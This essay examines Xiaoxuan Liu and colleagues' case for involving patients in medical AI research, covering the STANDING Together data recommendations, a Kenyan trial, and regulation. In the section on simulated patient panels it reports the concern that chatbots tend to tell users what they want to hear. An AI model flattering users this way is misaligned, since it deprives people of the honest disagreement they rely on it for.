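# Xiaoxuan Liu on patient and public involvement in medical AI evaluation

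## Xiaoxuan Liu's case for involving patients in medical AI

Xiaoxuan Liu is a clinician and researcher who studies how to test medical AI, meaning software that does health care tasks such as reading scans or suggesting diagnoses. She and her colleagues, many of them at the University of Birmingham, argue that patients and the public should help decide how developers build these tools, researchers test them and regulators govern them. Nearly all of the argument appears in papers with many authors, so it is as much her co-authors' as hers.

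Liu studied medicine at Birmingham, graduated in 2015 and worked as an eye doctor in the NHS, the UK's public health service. For her doctorate, she led the clinical validation of an automated way to measure inflammation inside the eye from scans. According to the University of Birmingham's *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD*, she is now Principal Scientist and Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI and previously worked as a health scientist at Apple. She has also helped write standards for the AI industry's products. She is an honorary associate professor at Birmingham, a deputy editor of the journal NEJM AI and a board member of the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, tests ways to regulate AI products.

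Those standards mostly concern evidence. In 2019 Liu and colleagues published a review comparing how well AI and health professionals detect disease from medical images. The SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines followed a year later, setting out what researchers should report when they plan a clinical trial of an AI tool and when they publish its results. She then turned to the data used to train these tools. BMJ Future Health's *Xiao Liu* credits her with starting STANDING Together, an international programme that produced 29 recommendations on how to document and use health datasets for AI. She led it with Alastair Denniston, a Birmingham eye specialist, and the university now lists it among the projects she "previously led".

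### How developers usually test medical AI

Developers usually evaluate a medical AI tool on a test set of past cases that were not used to train it. Each case has a label, often a specialist's opinion, and the tool's accuracy is the share of cases in which its output matches the label. High accuracy on a test set does not show whether the tool will work as well for patients at another hospital, whether doctors there will act on its advice, or whether acting on it will make patients healthier.

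Liu co-authored a trial in Kenya that tested the last of these questions. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) see most patients. The researchers randomly gave about half of 103 officers an AI assistant that read their notes as they typed and flagged possible mistakes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then rated a sample of the records. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the assistant.

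Patients did not measurably benefit. Agweyu and colleagues counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. That happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate favoured the assistant but was too uncertain to rule out no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

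Some of the good advice probably never reached the patient. The panel judged 918 of 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet the officers followed only 195 in full and ignored 232. Denniston, another co-author, gives a different reason in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*: many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway, so better reasoning can make little difference to their health.

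The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to reason better, so the result is weak evidence about what current AI could do in the same clinics. But other trials have found the same gap. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better health decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search.

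Agweyu and colleagues also say it is an open question what the main outcome of such a trial should be. A better model would not solve this problem. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most but are rare in primary care, and a measure specific to one disease misses most of what a general assistant does. Liu and her colleagues want patients to be among the people who choose the outcome.

### What involvement means

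This is usually called patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE). It means that patients and members of the public help to design, run and report research. *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative for AI* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition. People who take part in this way are called public contributors. They bring lived experience, which is what someone knows from having an illness, using health services or facing unequal care. The *American Medical Extended Reality Association Expert Consensus* (2025), which concerns medical uses of virtual reality and similar technology, also counts unpaid carers and people at risk of an illness as patients.

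Involvement, such as helping to plan a trial, is easy to confuse with taking part in one or supplying data about one's own health. Suppose a hospital wants to try out an AI tool that reads knee x-rays. Months before the trial starts, a woman with arthritis joins the planning team as a public contributor. The team intends to count how often the tool agrees with a radiologist. She tells them she would rather know whether people end up in less pain and can manage the stairs, and the team agrees to make a pain questionnaire the main measure.

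Later a man with a sore knee agrees to enter the trial. A doctor uses the tool to read his x-ray, and the man fills in the questionnaire that day and again six months later. His answers are a patient-reported outcome, which is a patient's own report of symptoms, function or quality of life, without anyone else's interpretation. They may determine whether the hospital buys the tool, but as a participant he had no say in which questions the team asked.

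Patients supply such reports outside trials too. A clinic may routinely hand out symptom questionnaires, and a developer may later train a model on the answers. Thousands of people can contribute to a model this way without having any say in what it is for. The field's language doesn't clearly separate contributing data from having a say. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *Embedding patient-reported outcomes at the heart of artificial intelligence health-care technologies* that questionnaires bring the "patient voice" into AI systems. They do so only in a limited sense, because patients are answering questions that somebody else wrote.

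Many participants in the Kenyan trial reported on themselves. Research assistants phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit, and 826 patients completed a satisfaction survey, with the same median score in both groups. Agweyu and colleagues name local researchers and clinicians, but no patients, as co-designers of the study.

Patient involvement can take many forms short of full partnership. In the 2026 trial described in *Patient-Centred Communication About AI-Related Information in Perioperative Care*, three advisers with lived experience reviewed the patient material and helped cut its technical and promotional wording. A public group later commented on a summary of the findings. Neither group had authority over the choice of outcomes. This counts as involvement by the definition above, and the researchers are open about how far it went, but it would not have given the woman with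 arthritis her pain questionnaire. Even this much is not the norm. Syversen, Umney and colleagues (2025) write in *How can we involve Patients?* that researchers in healthcare AI still do not widely involve patients and the public.

### The arguments for involving patients

Most of the case appears in two texts, and Liu is not the main voice in either. In the 2024 Nature Medicine comment by Gath and colleagues, "we" refers to the public contributors to STANDING Together. Jacqui Gath, an experienced contributor with a background in IT, is the first author, and four of the thirteen authors are contributors. Liu is the last and corresponding author. Samantha Cruz Rivera, a Birmingham researcher on patient-reported outcomes, wrote the first draft of the 2023 viewpoint. Liu was one of five people who conceived it, and she helped revise it.

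Liu has made few statements on involvement in her name alone. The most direct is in a 2022 University of Birmingham announcement, made when STANDING Together invited the public to join its Delphi study, in which participants vote on draft recommendations over several rounds. She said the invitation was meant to reach as many communities and individuals as possible, so that the recommendations would "truly represent what matters to our diverse community". In September 2026 she gave an interview about evaluation, *Beyond the Hype*, on the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast. The published summary covers reporting guidelines, what she learned from working in industry, and a future in which doctors spend more of their effort accompanying patients through illness, but it does not mention patients as designers of research.

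The simplest argument in these texts is that people who will bear the consequences of a tool know things that experts miss. Gath and colleagues write that contributors stand to benefit most from medical AI and will also live with the results if it goes wrong. Jude Beng, one of the contributors, calls them experts in the experience of their own families and communities. When only AI specialists and clinicians meet, the comment warns, they can "lose themselves in technical brilliance" and forget whom the work is for. This is plausible, since a person with a bad knee knows things about it that an x-ray does not record. But Gath and colleagues' evidence is their own account of taking part, and they do not describe a particular mistake that a contributor stopped the experts from making.

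A more specific argument is that patients can help identify groups whom an AI tool might harm. AI tools can work less well for some groups than for others, often because their data include too few people from those groups, and an overall accuracy figure can hide the difference. Gath and colleagues compare such a tool to a doctor who can diagnose pneumonia only in patients of one sex, ethnicity or social class, and no medical school would be allowed to produce such a doctor. Developers can find these differences only in groups that someone has thought to check. The contributors to STANDING Together differed in age, ethnicity, disability, country of origin and much else, and each brought some knowledge of unequal care. Gath, for instance, pointed out in the 2022 announcement that women are among the groups whom research has served badly.

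The comment thanks fifteen contributors by name, and a group that size will still have blind spots. Gath and colleagues accept this, writing that there is no single patient voice and that researchers should ask themselves who was missing and do better next time. The wide invitation to the Delphi study was one way to hear from people whom a small group could not represent.

The third argument, from a viewpoint by Cruz Rivera and colleagues, is that involving patients keeps measurement focused on what they value. Cruz Rivera and colleagues object that developers train and check many AI systems against clinicians' judgments when they could use patient outcomes. A tool that learns to agree with clinicians will also learn their biases. Their best example is knee pain, which people in underserved groups report more than others do, even when researchers try to correct for how severe the disease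 looks on an x-ray. In 2021 Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict the patient's own pain score from the x-ray. For underserved groups it predicted pain much more accurately than the radiologist did, and it accounted for much of the unexplained difference in pain between groups. Training the model to copy radiologists would not have rewarded it for finding what they were missing.

This is a strong argument for using patients' reports, but it needs another step to be an argument for involving patients. Researchers can decide to predict pain scores without consulting patients, and Cruz Rivera and colleagues do not say that Pierson's team consulted any. The viewpoint supplies the missing step in one of its six recommendations, which is that patients and the public should help design such research and choose the questionnaires. A questionnaire can be well tested and still miss what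 matters to the people who fill it in. The viewpoint also mentions treatments outside AI that extended life or saved money but that patients found unacceptable because of side effects or poor quality of life. If a trial doesn't measure these problems, doctors may learn of them only when patients stop taking the drug.

Finally, Gath and colleagues argue that involvement makes the result more trustworthy and the researchers more accountable. As evidence of trustworthiness, they report that the research team thought the contributors had improved the recommendations. But the team was judging its own project, and recommendations can deserve trust without the public placing any more trust in the tools that follow from them. Gath and colleagues' argument about accountability is democratic. They say research should serve the public interest, and public participation pushes it that way. Someone who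 believes that people should have a say in rules that affect them can accept this without a trial showing that the rules came out better. The say must be real, though, as one contributor to STANDING Together suggested in saying "We weren't here just for decoration!", and sitting on a committee without changing anything does not count.

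## How patients and the public helped write the STANDING Together standards

Members of the public took part in nearly every stage of STANDING Together, but they had much more power to change the result at some stages than at others. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates, numbers and voting rules. Liu led the study design and the funding bid, and wrote the first draft of the paper with four other researchers.

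### Drafting the recommendations

The programme started in December 2021 with two members of the public among its co-investigators, the people who share responsibility for a funded study. *STANDING Together*, a 2022 conference poster by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, names Jacqui Gath and Cyrus Espinosa as the public co-applicants. The 2024 paper also reports two, one of whom is Adewale Adebajo, a contributor from Sheffield. A committee of 12 public contributors met every three months to advise on what the recommendations should cover and check that the wording was inclusive, respectful and accurate.

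The researchers began by reviewing existing standards for health data and surveying people who work with such data, then used the results to compile a long list of possible recommendations. The committee and a working group of 23 experts approved the list, and the researchers merged similar ideas into 30 draft items. The recommendations therefore came mostly from published standards and professionals. Committee members could comment on them, but the paper's main text does not say whether any item came from a committee member.

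### Three rounds of voting

For the Delphi study that followed, the researchers wrote the survey with patient partners and tested it on the committee and the working group. They defined the key terms, recorded an audio version of all the text and opened each survey with short videos about the technical ideas. Participants rated every item on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include" and could add comments.

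In September and October 2022, 194 people completed the first survey round. The researchers revised the items and showed participants the old and new wording side by side, and 106 people completed the second round that winter. On average across all the rounds, 15.6% of participants were members of the public, 30.5% were computer or data scientists, and 20.5% were health professionals. If the public's share was the same in every round, about 30 members of the public voted in the first.

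Those 30 people could not have voted an item out by themselves, and larger groups would have struggled too, because the researchers had decided in advance to drop an item only if at least 75% of respondents wanted to exclude it. An item could therefore survive even if most people disliked it. The surveys removed nothing. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may accept most items. The comments probably mattered more than the votes, because the researchers used them to rewrite the items.

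The team then opened the draft to public consultation for four weeks. According to the University of Birmingham's *Consultation launched on data standards for reducing bias in AI health tech*, more than 250 people and organisations had by then contributed to the 30 recommendations. The consultation produced one new item, which 71 people voted on in an extra survey round in April and May 2023.

This is the only change linked to the consultation in the paper's main text. A patient may have proposed it, but researchers and companies could also respond. An appendix shows how each item's wording and votes changed. Alderman and colleagues will share the raw votes on request but not the written comments, so an outsider cannot easily trace a patient's suggestion to the final text.

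### What three votes could do

The last vote took place in June 2023 at a two-day meeting in Birmingham, which Liu hosted and Denniston chaired. Three of the 26 voters came from the public committee: Adebajo, Jude Beng and Cassandra Leung. Other patients may have attended, because the organisers invited patients as well as professionals, but the paper doesn't give a number. The research team ran the event but had no vote.

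The group could rewrite each item before voting on it, and the changes appeared live on a screen. An item then needed at least 70% of the votes to be kept, which meant 19 out of 26. Blocking an item therefore took eight votes, so the three committee members could not do it without five others.

They would have had more influence by abstaining together than by voting no. If 10% or more of the voters abstained, the vote did not count and the group had to discuss the item again, and anyone who had abstained could explain why. With 26 voters, two abstentions came to 7.7% and three to 11.5%, so the three of them on the committee were just enough to reopen a discussion.

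Any other three voters had the same power, and Alderman and colleagues do not report whether anyone used it. It fell well short of a veto, since the group could pass the item at the second attempt. But the committee members could argue for different wording before any vote, and by then they knew the project well, whereas 19 of the 26 voters had played no part in designing the study.

The surveys kept every item unless three quarters of respondents opposed it, whereas this meeting dropped any item that fewer than 70% supported. The group considered 32 items, one of them new, and removed three. As far as the published numbers show, the public had a smaller share of the votes (11.5%) at the meeting, where items were easier to remove. STANDING Together released the remaining 29 recommendations on 30 October 2023, and the programme finished the following month.

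### What the contributors learned

In their 2024 comment, Gath and colleagues describe the project from the contributors' perspective and emphasize joining early most. Public members helped design the study, including the consensus process, and one argues that contributors can help researchers resolve ethical dilemmas before anyone applies for funding. The 2022 poster had described the committee's job more narrowly, as help with "moral and ethical issues", but two years later a contributor wrote that "limiting our input to a limited set of activities doesn't work".

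Contributors praised how the project was organised, including the pay. The team paid committee members for their time at the final meeting, offered everyone there travel expenses and let people bring a carer. Survey respondents were not paid, which probably put patients at a disadvantage, because a data scientist can often answer a survey about data standards during working hours, while a patient usually has to do it in her own time.

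Some contributors knew nothing about AI, while others worked in digital jobs. The researchers produced explainers on how developers train and test medical AI and how unrepresentative data can cause harm. They also named a person contributors could ask for help. Most people liked this arrangement, but one saw a risk that public members would have to work out for themselves what they didn't know. Someone new to AI can't easily ask about a concept she has never heard of. Gath and colleagues suggest that researchers plan the training at the outset and include its cost in the funding application.

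It also took work to make newcomers comfortable enough to raise concerns. One contributor had co-written the UK's national standards for public involvement, while others had never done anything of the kind. The Guidelines International Network (GIN, 2025) similarly warns, in a toolkit for people who write clinical guidelines, that meetings tend to include only a few patients and that vulnerable people may feel threatened in a room of health professionals. Two of the three committee members at the Birmingham meeting, Adebajo and Beng, had public involvement roles at Sheffield research institutions. Their experience must have helped them among regulators and academics, but it also made them less typical of patients in general.

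Most committee meetings took place online. Gath and colleagues worry that this shuts out people without the necessary skills, though they note that in-person meetings exclude others, such as people who cannot leave home or travel far. The researchers supplied documents in accessible formats and offered individual check-ins. Alderman and colleagues add that working mainly in English will have excluded some people. They also give a questionnaire available only in particular languages as an example of how a dataset can leave people out.

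### The charge of tokenism

Critics have long complained that much involvement in health research is token. In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) call involvement token when researchers involve people mainly because somebody requires it, or when they talk to one person and treat the answers as those of a whole group. Lammons and colleagues support involvement (three of the four work in it and the fourth is a member of the public), but they think demands for speed and value for money have made both failings more likely.

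STANDING Together does fairly well on the second count. Its team heard from many people, and the 2022 poster already acknowledged that "we don't fully represent the whole wider population". The first is harder to judge from outside. The contributors' reply that they were not there for decoration rests on their having sat on the steering group, helped write the study protocols, co-authored papers and helped plan what came next. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a 2025 paper about the recommendations, also credits the committee with giving "operational and strategic steer".

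This is much more than a token committee gets to do, but an example of something the contributors changed would make the case more convincing. A good candidate is the project's scope. The funders originally paid for a project about bias related to race and ethnicity, and the team widened it to cover any characteristic linked to worse health in a particular setting. People with varied experience of unequal care might well have pushed for that, but Alderman and colleagues do not say who did. They credit the diversity of the whole collaboration for the flexibility of the result.

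Researchers can record such changes. Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, object that researchers in medical AI mostly ask patients for their views on a tool and rarely let them decide what it is for. They trained 11 people with heart failure, then held a two-day workshop where the patients redesigned a tool that predicts cardiovascular risk, for use in decisions such as whether to send an emergency patient home. Two groups worked separately, and both turned a tool for clinicians into a tool for patients, though developers may never build either version. Both groups wanted the tool to describe the risk in words and to withhold any prediction it could not make reliably.

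The only assessment of how much the contributors influenced STANDING Together comes from people involved in the project, and no second team wrote the same standards without patients for comparison. This problem is common in the field. Lammons et al. (2025) reviewed research on the effects of involvement and called for more robust evaluation of it. The contributors clearly had real work to do, but it remains unclear how different the 29 recommendations would have been without them.

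### A patient who changed an analysis

A smaller project in Cambridge provides the kind of example missing here. *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence* (Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues, 2022) describes an advisory group for research that uses health records to study severe mental illness. Of the nine people who applied, five became full members and a sixth advised remotely. The whole group met every six months for two years, with smaller meetings about particular projects roughly every two months.

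One of the patients proposed a study of lithium, an effective drug for bipolar disorder that can damage the kidneys after long use. The patient wanted to know whether the kidneys recover when people stop taking it. The researchers used hospital records to fit a model in which kidney function changes at different rates when a person is on and off lithium.

The patient then told them that some people take lithium irregularly and start again a few days before a blood test, so that the test finds the drug. A researcher who trusts the test results in the records will count months without lithium as months on it, which blurs the difference between the two rates. Banerjee and colleagues had not known this, and they adjusted the analysis to allow for it.

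The study still didn't answer the patient's question. Records from a few thousand people gave an inconclusive result, and the researchers asked the group whether they should apply for more data. They also showed members a tool that illustrates how more data can improve a model, so the question wasn't entirely neutral. Banerjee and colleagues say they hope involvement will help people trust and accept AI. That aim can hinder criticism, because patients who understand a project well may reasonably decide not to trust it.

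In the group's other project, the researchers themselves chose the question of how to predict early death in people with schizophrenia. After talking to patients, the researchers decided to build a model whose predictions they could explain.

Six people advising one research team can have this sort of influence more easily than 12 advising on an international standard, which also has to suit regulators, companies and data scientists in many countries. The Cambridge group still took a lot of work. A research nurse managed the involvement and met every applicant, and the researchers taught members some statistics, starting with the equation for a straight line. Banerjee and colleagues accept that many projects cannot afford a dedicated manager and that their own volunteers may not have represented marginalised patients.

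### Simulated patients

Some researchers now hope to get round these problems with generative AI. The Panelyze platform uses Anthropic's Claude to create fictional patients from groups that patient and public involvement tends to miss, and has them hold a structured debate led by a simulated involvement officer. NHS Golden Jubilee, a Scottish hospital, has also tried simulated panels. The hospital found that professional involvement coordinators rated the AI's feedback as comparable to a human panel's in relevance and value, according to the health technology news site HTN (2025). Colin Berry, the hospital's director of research, says the approach is meant to expand access to human input without replacing it.

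Lammons and colleagues wrote their 2026 opinion piece, which reports no experiment, largely in response to Panelyze. They argue that a chatbot produces text from patterns in its training data, which may underrepresent or distort the groups that a simulated panel is supposed to add. Chatbots also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is a serious fault in an adviser whose job is to disagree. A team under pressure to save money may start with simulated patients as a first step and gradually stop talking to real ones.

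The coordinators' ratings suggest that the AI's feedback reads like a panel's, but they don't settle whether these worries are justified. A coordinator can't tell from reading the feedback whether the missing patients would have said the same. Picker, a charity that specialises in patient experience, came closer to testing this when it compared four AI systems' accounts of patients' experiences with the findings of the 2024 NHS survey of hospital inpatients. The systems generally got the headline results right, but they were more likely to reframe the findings on inequalities, which matter most for a panel meant to stand in for neglected groups.

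Better models may fix much of this. A good one might well have warned the Cambridge researchers about irregular lithium use, if patients or doctors had written about it somewhere. Lammons and colleagues reply that even an accurate chatbot could not replace patients, because involvement is also meant to give people influence over research that affects them and to change how researchers think. This is their stronger argument. Unlike a fictional patient, the Cambridge patient had a personal interest in the answer and could hold the researchers to account for what they did with the idea.

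They accept some uses of AI in involvement. Their checklist tells researchers that if a person could answer a question from lived experience, they should ask at least one such person. It also supports using AI to help real people take part, for example through captions and translation. Translation would have helped STANDING Together, whose surveys were open to people worldwide but hard to answer for anyone who did not read English.

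## Patient involvement in bias testing, regulation and trust

Of the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 are for curators, the people who compile health datasets, and 11 are for those who use the data to build or test an AI tool. Patients may know which groups a tool is likely to work poorly for, but testers can check this only if curators have recorded who belongs to those groups.

### From lived experience to a test

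Under recommendation 1.4b, curators should describe what any patient groups or advisory boards did in making the dataset. They should also report any efforts to share the data or findings with the people who contributed, and any feedback that affects how others should interpret the data. Alderman and colleagues suggest that contributors could check whether their records match how they see themselves. Curators who shared nothing can comply by saying so and giving a reason, such as cost.

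Recommendation 1.2b covers characteristics such as ethnicity, sex and disability. People should report these themselves wherever possible. If a clinician recorded them or software inferred them, curators should explain how. Curators should also report how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", because these categories can hide a group. For example, if a form has no option that fits someone, she may be recorded as "other", and nobody can later check how well a tool works for people like her.

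More detailed data can put people at risk. In some countries, for example, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. When individual records might identify or endanger people, curators should publish only group totals.

In 2021 Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues used the term "health data poverty" for people's inability to benefit from an innovation because too little data represents them. Alderman and colleagues cite that paper when they ask curators to explain whom data collection may have excluded. Someone who has trouble moving around may miss the screening appointment for a trial, and someone who can't afford the journey to hospital will have gaps in their records. New tools therefore often work worst for the people who find it hardest to get care.

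Testers then have to decide which groups to check. Under Recommendation 2.2a, they should name "contextualised groups of interest" in advance, meaning groups known or suspected to have worse health outcomes in the setting where the tool will be used. They can find these groups by reading earlier research, asking specialists, analysing data or consulting people with relevant lived experience. Because these are alternatives, a team can follow the recommendation without speaking to any patients.

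Naming the groups in advance makes it harder for a developer to report only the favorable comparisons. It also helps distinguish real gaps from those due to chance. If a team checks 20 groups, and each check has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a gap that isn't there, the team should expect about one false alarm.

Testers should report the tool's performance for each named group, along with the uncertainty in each result (2.2d). They should then look for gaps that nobody predicted (2.2e), including in combined groups such as young women. If they find a gap, or can't rule one out, they should describe what it could mean for patients and plan how to monitor and reduce the risk (2.4a).

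### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital tests a tool that reads doctors' notes and flags patients who may have a serious disease. Of 1,000 people in the test data who had the disease, the tool flagged 900, or 90%. A public contributor who often translates for her mother at appointments doubts that it works this well for everyone. She says that when a consultation goes through an interpreter, the doctor has less time and writes less down, so the tool has less to read. The team separates out the patients who needed an interpreter.

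| Patients with the disease | Number | Found | Missed | Share found (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% (90% to 94%) |
| Interpreter | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% (63% to 80%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% (88% to 92%) |

The tool misses 28% of the patients who needed an interpreter and 8% of the others. This gap is hard to see in the overall figure because nine in ten patients did not need an interpreter. Even if the tool had missed every patient who needed one, it would still have found 83% of patients overall.

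The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the results reasonably well. For the smaller group it is wide, but even its upper end is well below the figure for everyone else, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the data had included only ten patients who needed an interpreter and the tool had found seven, the interval would have run from about 40% to 89%. The hospital could not then have told whether the tool was dangerous for this group or worked almost as well for them as for everyone else.

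The contributor could tell the team where to look, but she could not add the patients missing from the data. Her suggestion would also have been useless if the hospital had not recorded who needed an interpreter, and a careful data scientist might have had the same idea.

More data does not remove every bias. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimated how much care patients needed from past spending on their care. Health services had spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as less ill than they were. Adding more records of the same kind would have repeated the mistake.

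In the invented hospital, a plan under 2.4a might have a doctor read the unflagged notes from interpreted appointments, but longer appointments would address the cause. Liu made a similar point in *New recommendations to increase transparency and tackle potential bias in medical AI* (2024), an announcement from the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, where she co-led work on data and diagnostics. She compared data to a mirror that reflects society, and said that trying to solve the problem by fixing the data is "like wiping the mirror to remove a stain on your shirt".

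### Harm that accuracy figures miss

Alderman and colleagues count more than missed cases as harm. Regulators define harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. STANDING Together uses a broader definition that includes any "adverse lived experiences" resulting from a system's use. Under this definition, a tool can do harm by helping one group more than another and so widening a health gap.

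The definition also includes "testimonial injustice", which here means treating a person's own account as less reliable than an algorithm's output. For instance, a doctor may dismiss a patient's report that her pain is getting worse because the software rated her scan as normal. The software may have read the scan correctly. Testers would have to ask patients whether they were disbelieved, because checking the software's accuracy would not reveal it.

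This part of the definition is hard to apply because an algorithm will sometimes be more reliable than a patient's memory, and a doctor who follows the algorithm in such a case has not obviously wronged anyone. Alderman and colleagues do not explain how a tester should distinguish these cases from ones in which the patient is wronged.

### Who uses the recommendations

The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator, funder or other organisation requires them. Alderman and colleagues would rather have developers write a reflection on each item than tick a box. They accept that small teams may struggle to find the time and money, and they ask funders to pay for the extra work.

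The project did involve people who could require the standards. Its co-authors included two employees of the UK regulator, the MHRA, and editors from *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Nature Medicine* and *NEJM AI*. The MHRA put STANDING Together on its roadmap for regulating medical software and AI, as a tool for identifying bias. In 2021 the MHRA had agreed with the US and Canadian regulators that datasets should represent the patients a product is intended for. The recommendations give manufacturers a way to show that their datasets do.

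There is little evidence that the recommendations have been used since then. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *Making artificial intelligence more inclusive* credits the project with an impact on UK and international policy, including regulation and funding, but names no regulator, funder or journal that requires the recommendations. *The Lancet Digital Health* and *NEJM AI* both published them, but that does not mean either journal requires authors to follow them.

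The UK has been rewriting its rules, and in September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. Denniston, who led STANDING Together with Liu, chairs it. Another member runs the Health Foundation, which helped fund STANDING Together. These connections give the standards a good chance of influencing regulation, but they also mean that some of the people judging such ideas helped produce or fund them.

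Patients had less direct power. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists 12 core members, including doctors, researchers, a lawyer and heads of health organisations, but describes none of them as a patient or public member. The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, can speak up for patients, but she holds the seat as an official, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare* nevertheless describes the commission as bringing together experts from "patient groups, the public" and other fields, which may refer to its four working groups.

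The commission received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). People with strong views are more likely to answer such a call, so the 73% may not reflect public opinion. The commission also held public deliberation events and sought out groups that officials seldom hear from (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). It published its 44 final recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them the following month (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026).

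The MHRA set a high standard for this work in the foreword to its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*, which states that AI's future "should be shaped with" patients, healthcare professionals and the public. Consultation can greatly influence recommendations, but people at a public event can't vote on the final wording, as three public committee members could at the STANDING Together meeting in Birmingham.

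### What researchers must report

Journals can also encourage involvement by making researchers report it. Liu helped write several of the guidelines that journals use for AI studies, and their requirements on involvement differ. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for studies of prediction models, researchers should describe any patient and public involvement or state that there was none. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early tests of AI in clinics, also has an item on how patients were involved.

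The 2020 guidelines for full trials, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, added no item on patient involvement. But they supplement the general SPIRIT and CONSORT guidelines, and the 2025 editions of both cover involvement. A researcher who follows the current general guideline along with its AI supplement will therefore have to address it.

Such rules show when involvement is lacking, but they don't require it. The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA), which reviews proposals for health research, has more leverage because it can ask about involvement before a study begins. Syversen and colleagues, most of them doctoral students in medical AI at Leeds, write that some applications for HRA approval explicitly require involvement. One student warned that involvement can "feel like a box-ticking exercise" if it is done badly.

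The students who were developing new algorithms or tools for other researchers feared that compulsory involvement would waste patients' time. One who worked on microscope images of tissue found it hard to see where patients fitted in, because the pathologists who would use the tool rarely meet them. But Syversen said that consulting patients before collecting data would have prevented some of the project's problems. Another student had noticed that clinicians often want efficiency where patients want caution. Requiring involvement in every project will produce some token meetings, but without a requirement, a team like Syversen's can easily consult patients too late.

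### Does involvement build trust?

Supporters often argue that involvement will make people trust medical AI. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a tool, whereas a tool is trustworthy if relying on it is sensible. Involvement can affect the two differently. In the invented hospital, the contributor's question helped the team use the tool more safely, but patients who need an interpreter have good reason to trust it less until the hospital fixes the problem. A company could also raise trust without making its tool more trustworthy, by advertising its patient panel and ignoring the panel's advice.

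An early UK study shows how little evidence supported the argument. For *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, Lammons, Silkens and colleagues (2023) held three online focus groups with 17 members of the public who already worked with health researchers. The team paid participants £25 an hour, and two of the 17 helped analyse the transcripts. Participants hoped AI would shorten waiting times and catch disease earlier, and worried about security, bias and the loss of human contact.

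Lammons and colleagues concluded that early involvement is crucial to increase the chances that the public will accept AI. Their study could not test this, because every participant was already involved in research and there was no comparison group. The researchers acknowledged the first limitation, writing that the participants did not represent the general public.

Some participants also thought AI would be fairer than people because a patient's skin colour would not influence it. But Alderman and colleagues note that researchers have found chest x-ray tools that miss more disease in underserved groups. These participants' reason for trusting AI is often false, and good involvement should have made them more doubtful.

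The attitudes recorded in 2023 are now old, and many people have since tried AI for themselves. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, cites a March 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. She also cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about 78% of Americans were open to AI explaining information to patients, but 51% worried about privacy and 47% thought AI would damage doctor-patient relationships.

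The Pew figures suggest that people trust AI with some jobs more than others, so a single measure of "trust in medical AI" would hide those differences. The figures don't show whether people would feel differently about a tool that patients helped design.

In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Hughes says patients told the UK commission that they want to know when clinicians are using AI, to have it support clinicians rather than replace them, and to have clear accountability. A hospital could meet all three conditions with a tool that no patient had helped to design. The commission may still have learned of these conditions by involving patients, which is a more modest benefit than making people trust the result.

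None of this research compared trust in a tool developed with patients to trust in a similar tool developed without them. Researchers could describe one tool to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one group that patients had helped design it. This would measure how the announcement affected trust. To find out whether involvement made tools more trustworthy, researchers would have to compare the tools, including how often they fail for the patient groups most at risk.

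### Advice for people who use chatbots

Trusting a chatbot too much can be as dangerous as trusting it too little. Alderman, Liu and others are writing advice for people who ask general-purpose chatbots about their health. *Building The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* (Khair, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which has 19 authors including Liu, announced the project in February. Liu also co-wrote CHART, a separate 2025 guideline on what researchers should report when they study chatbots' health advice.

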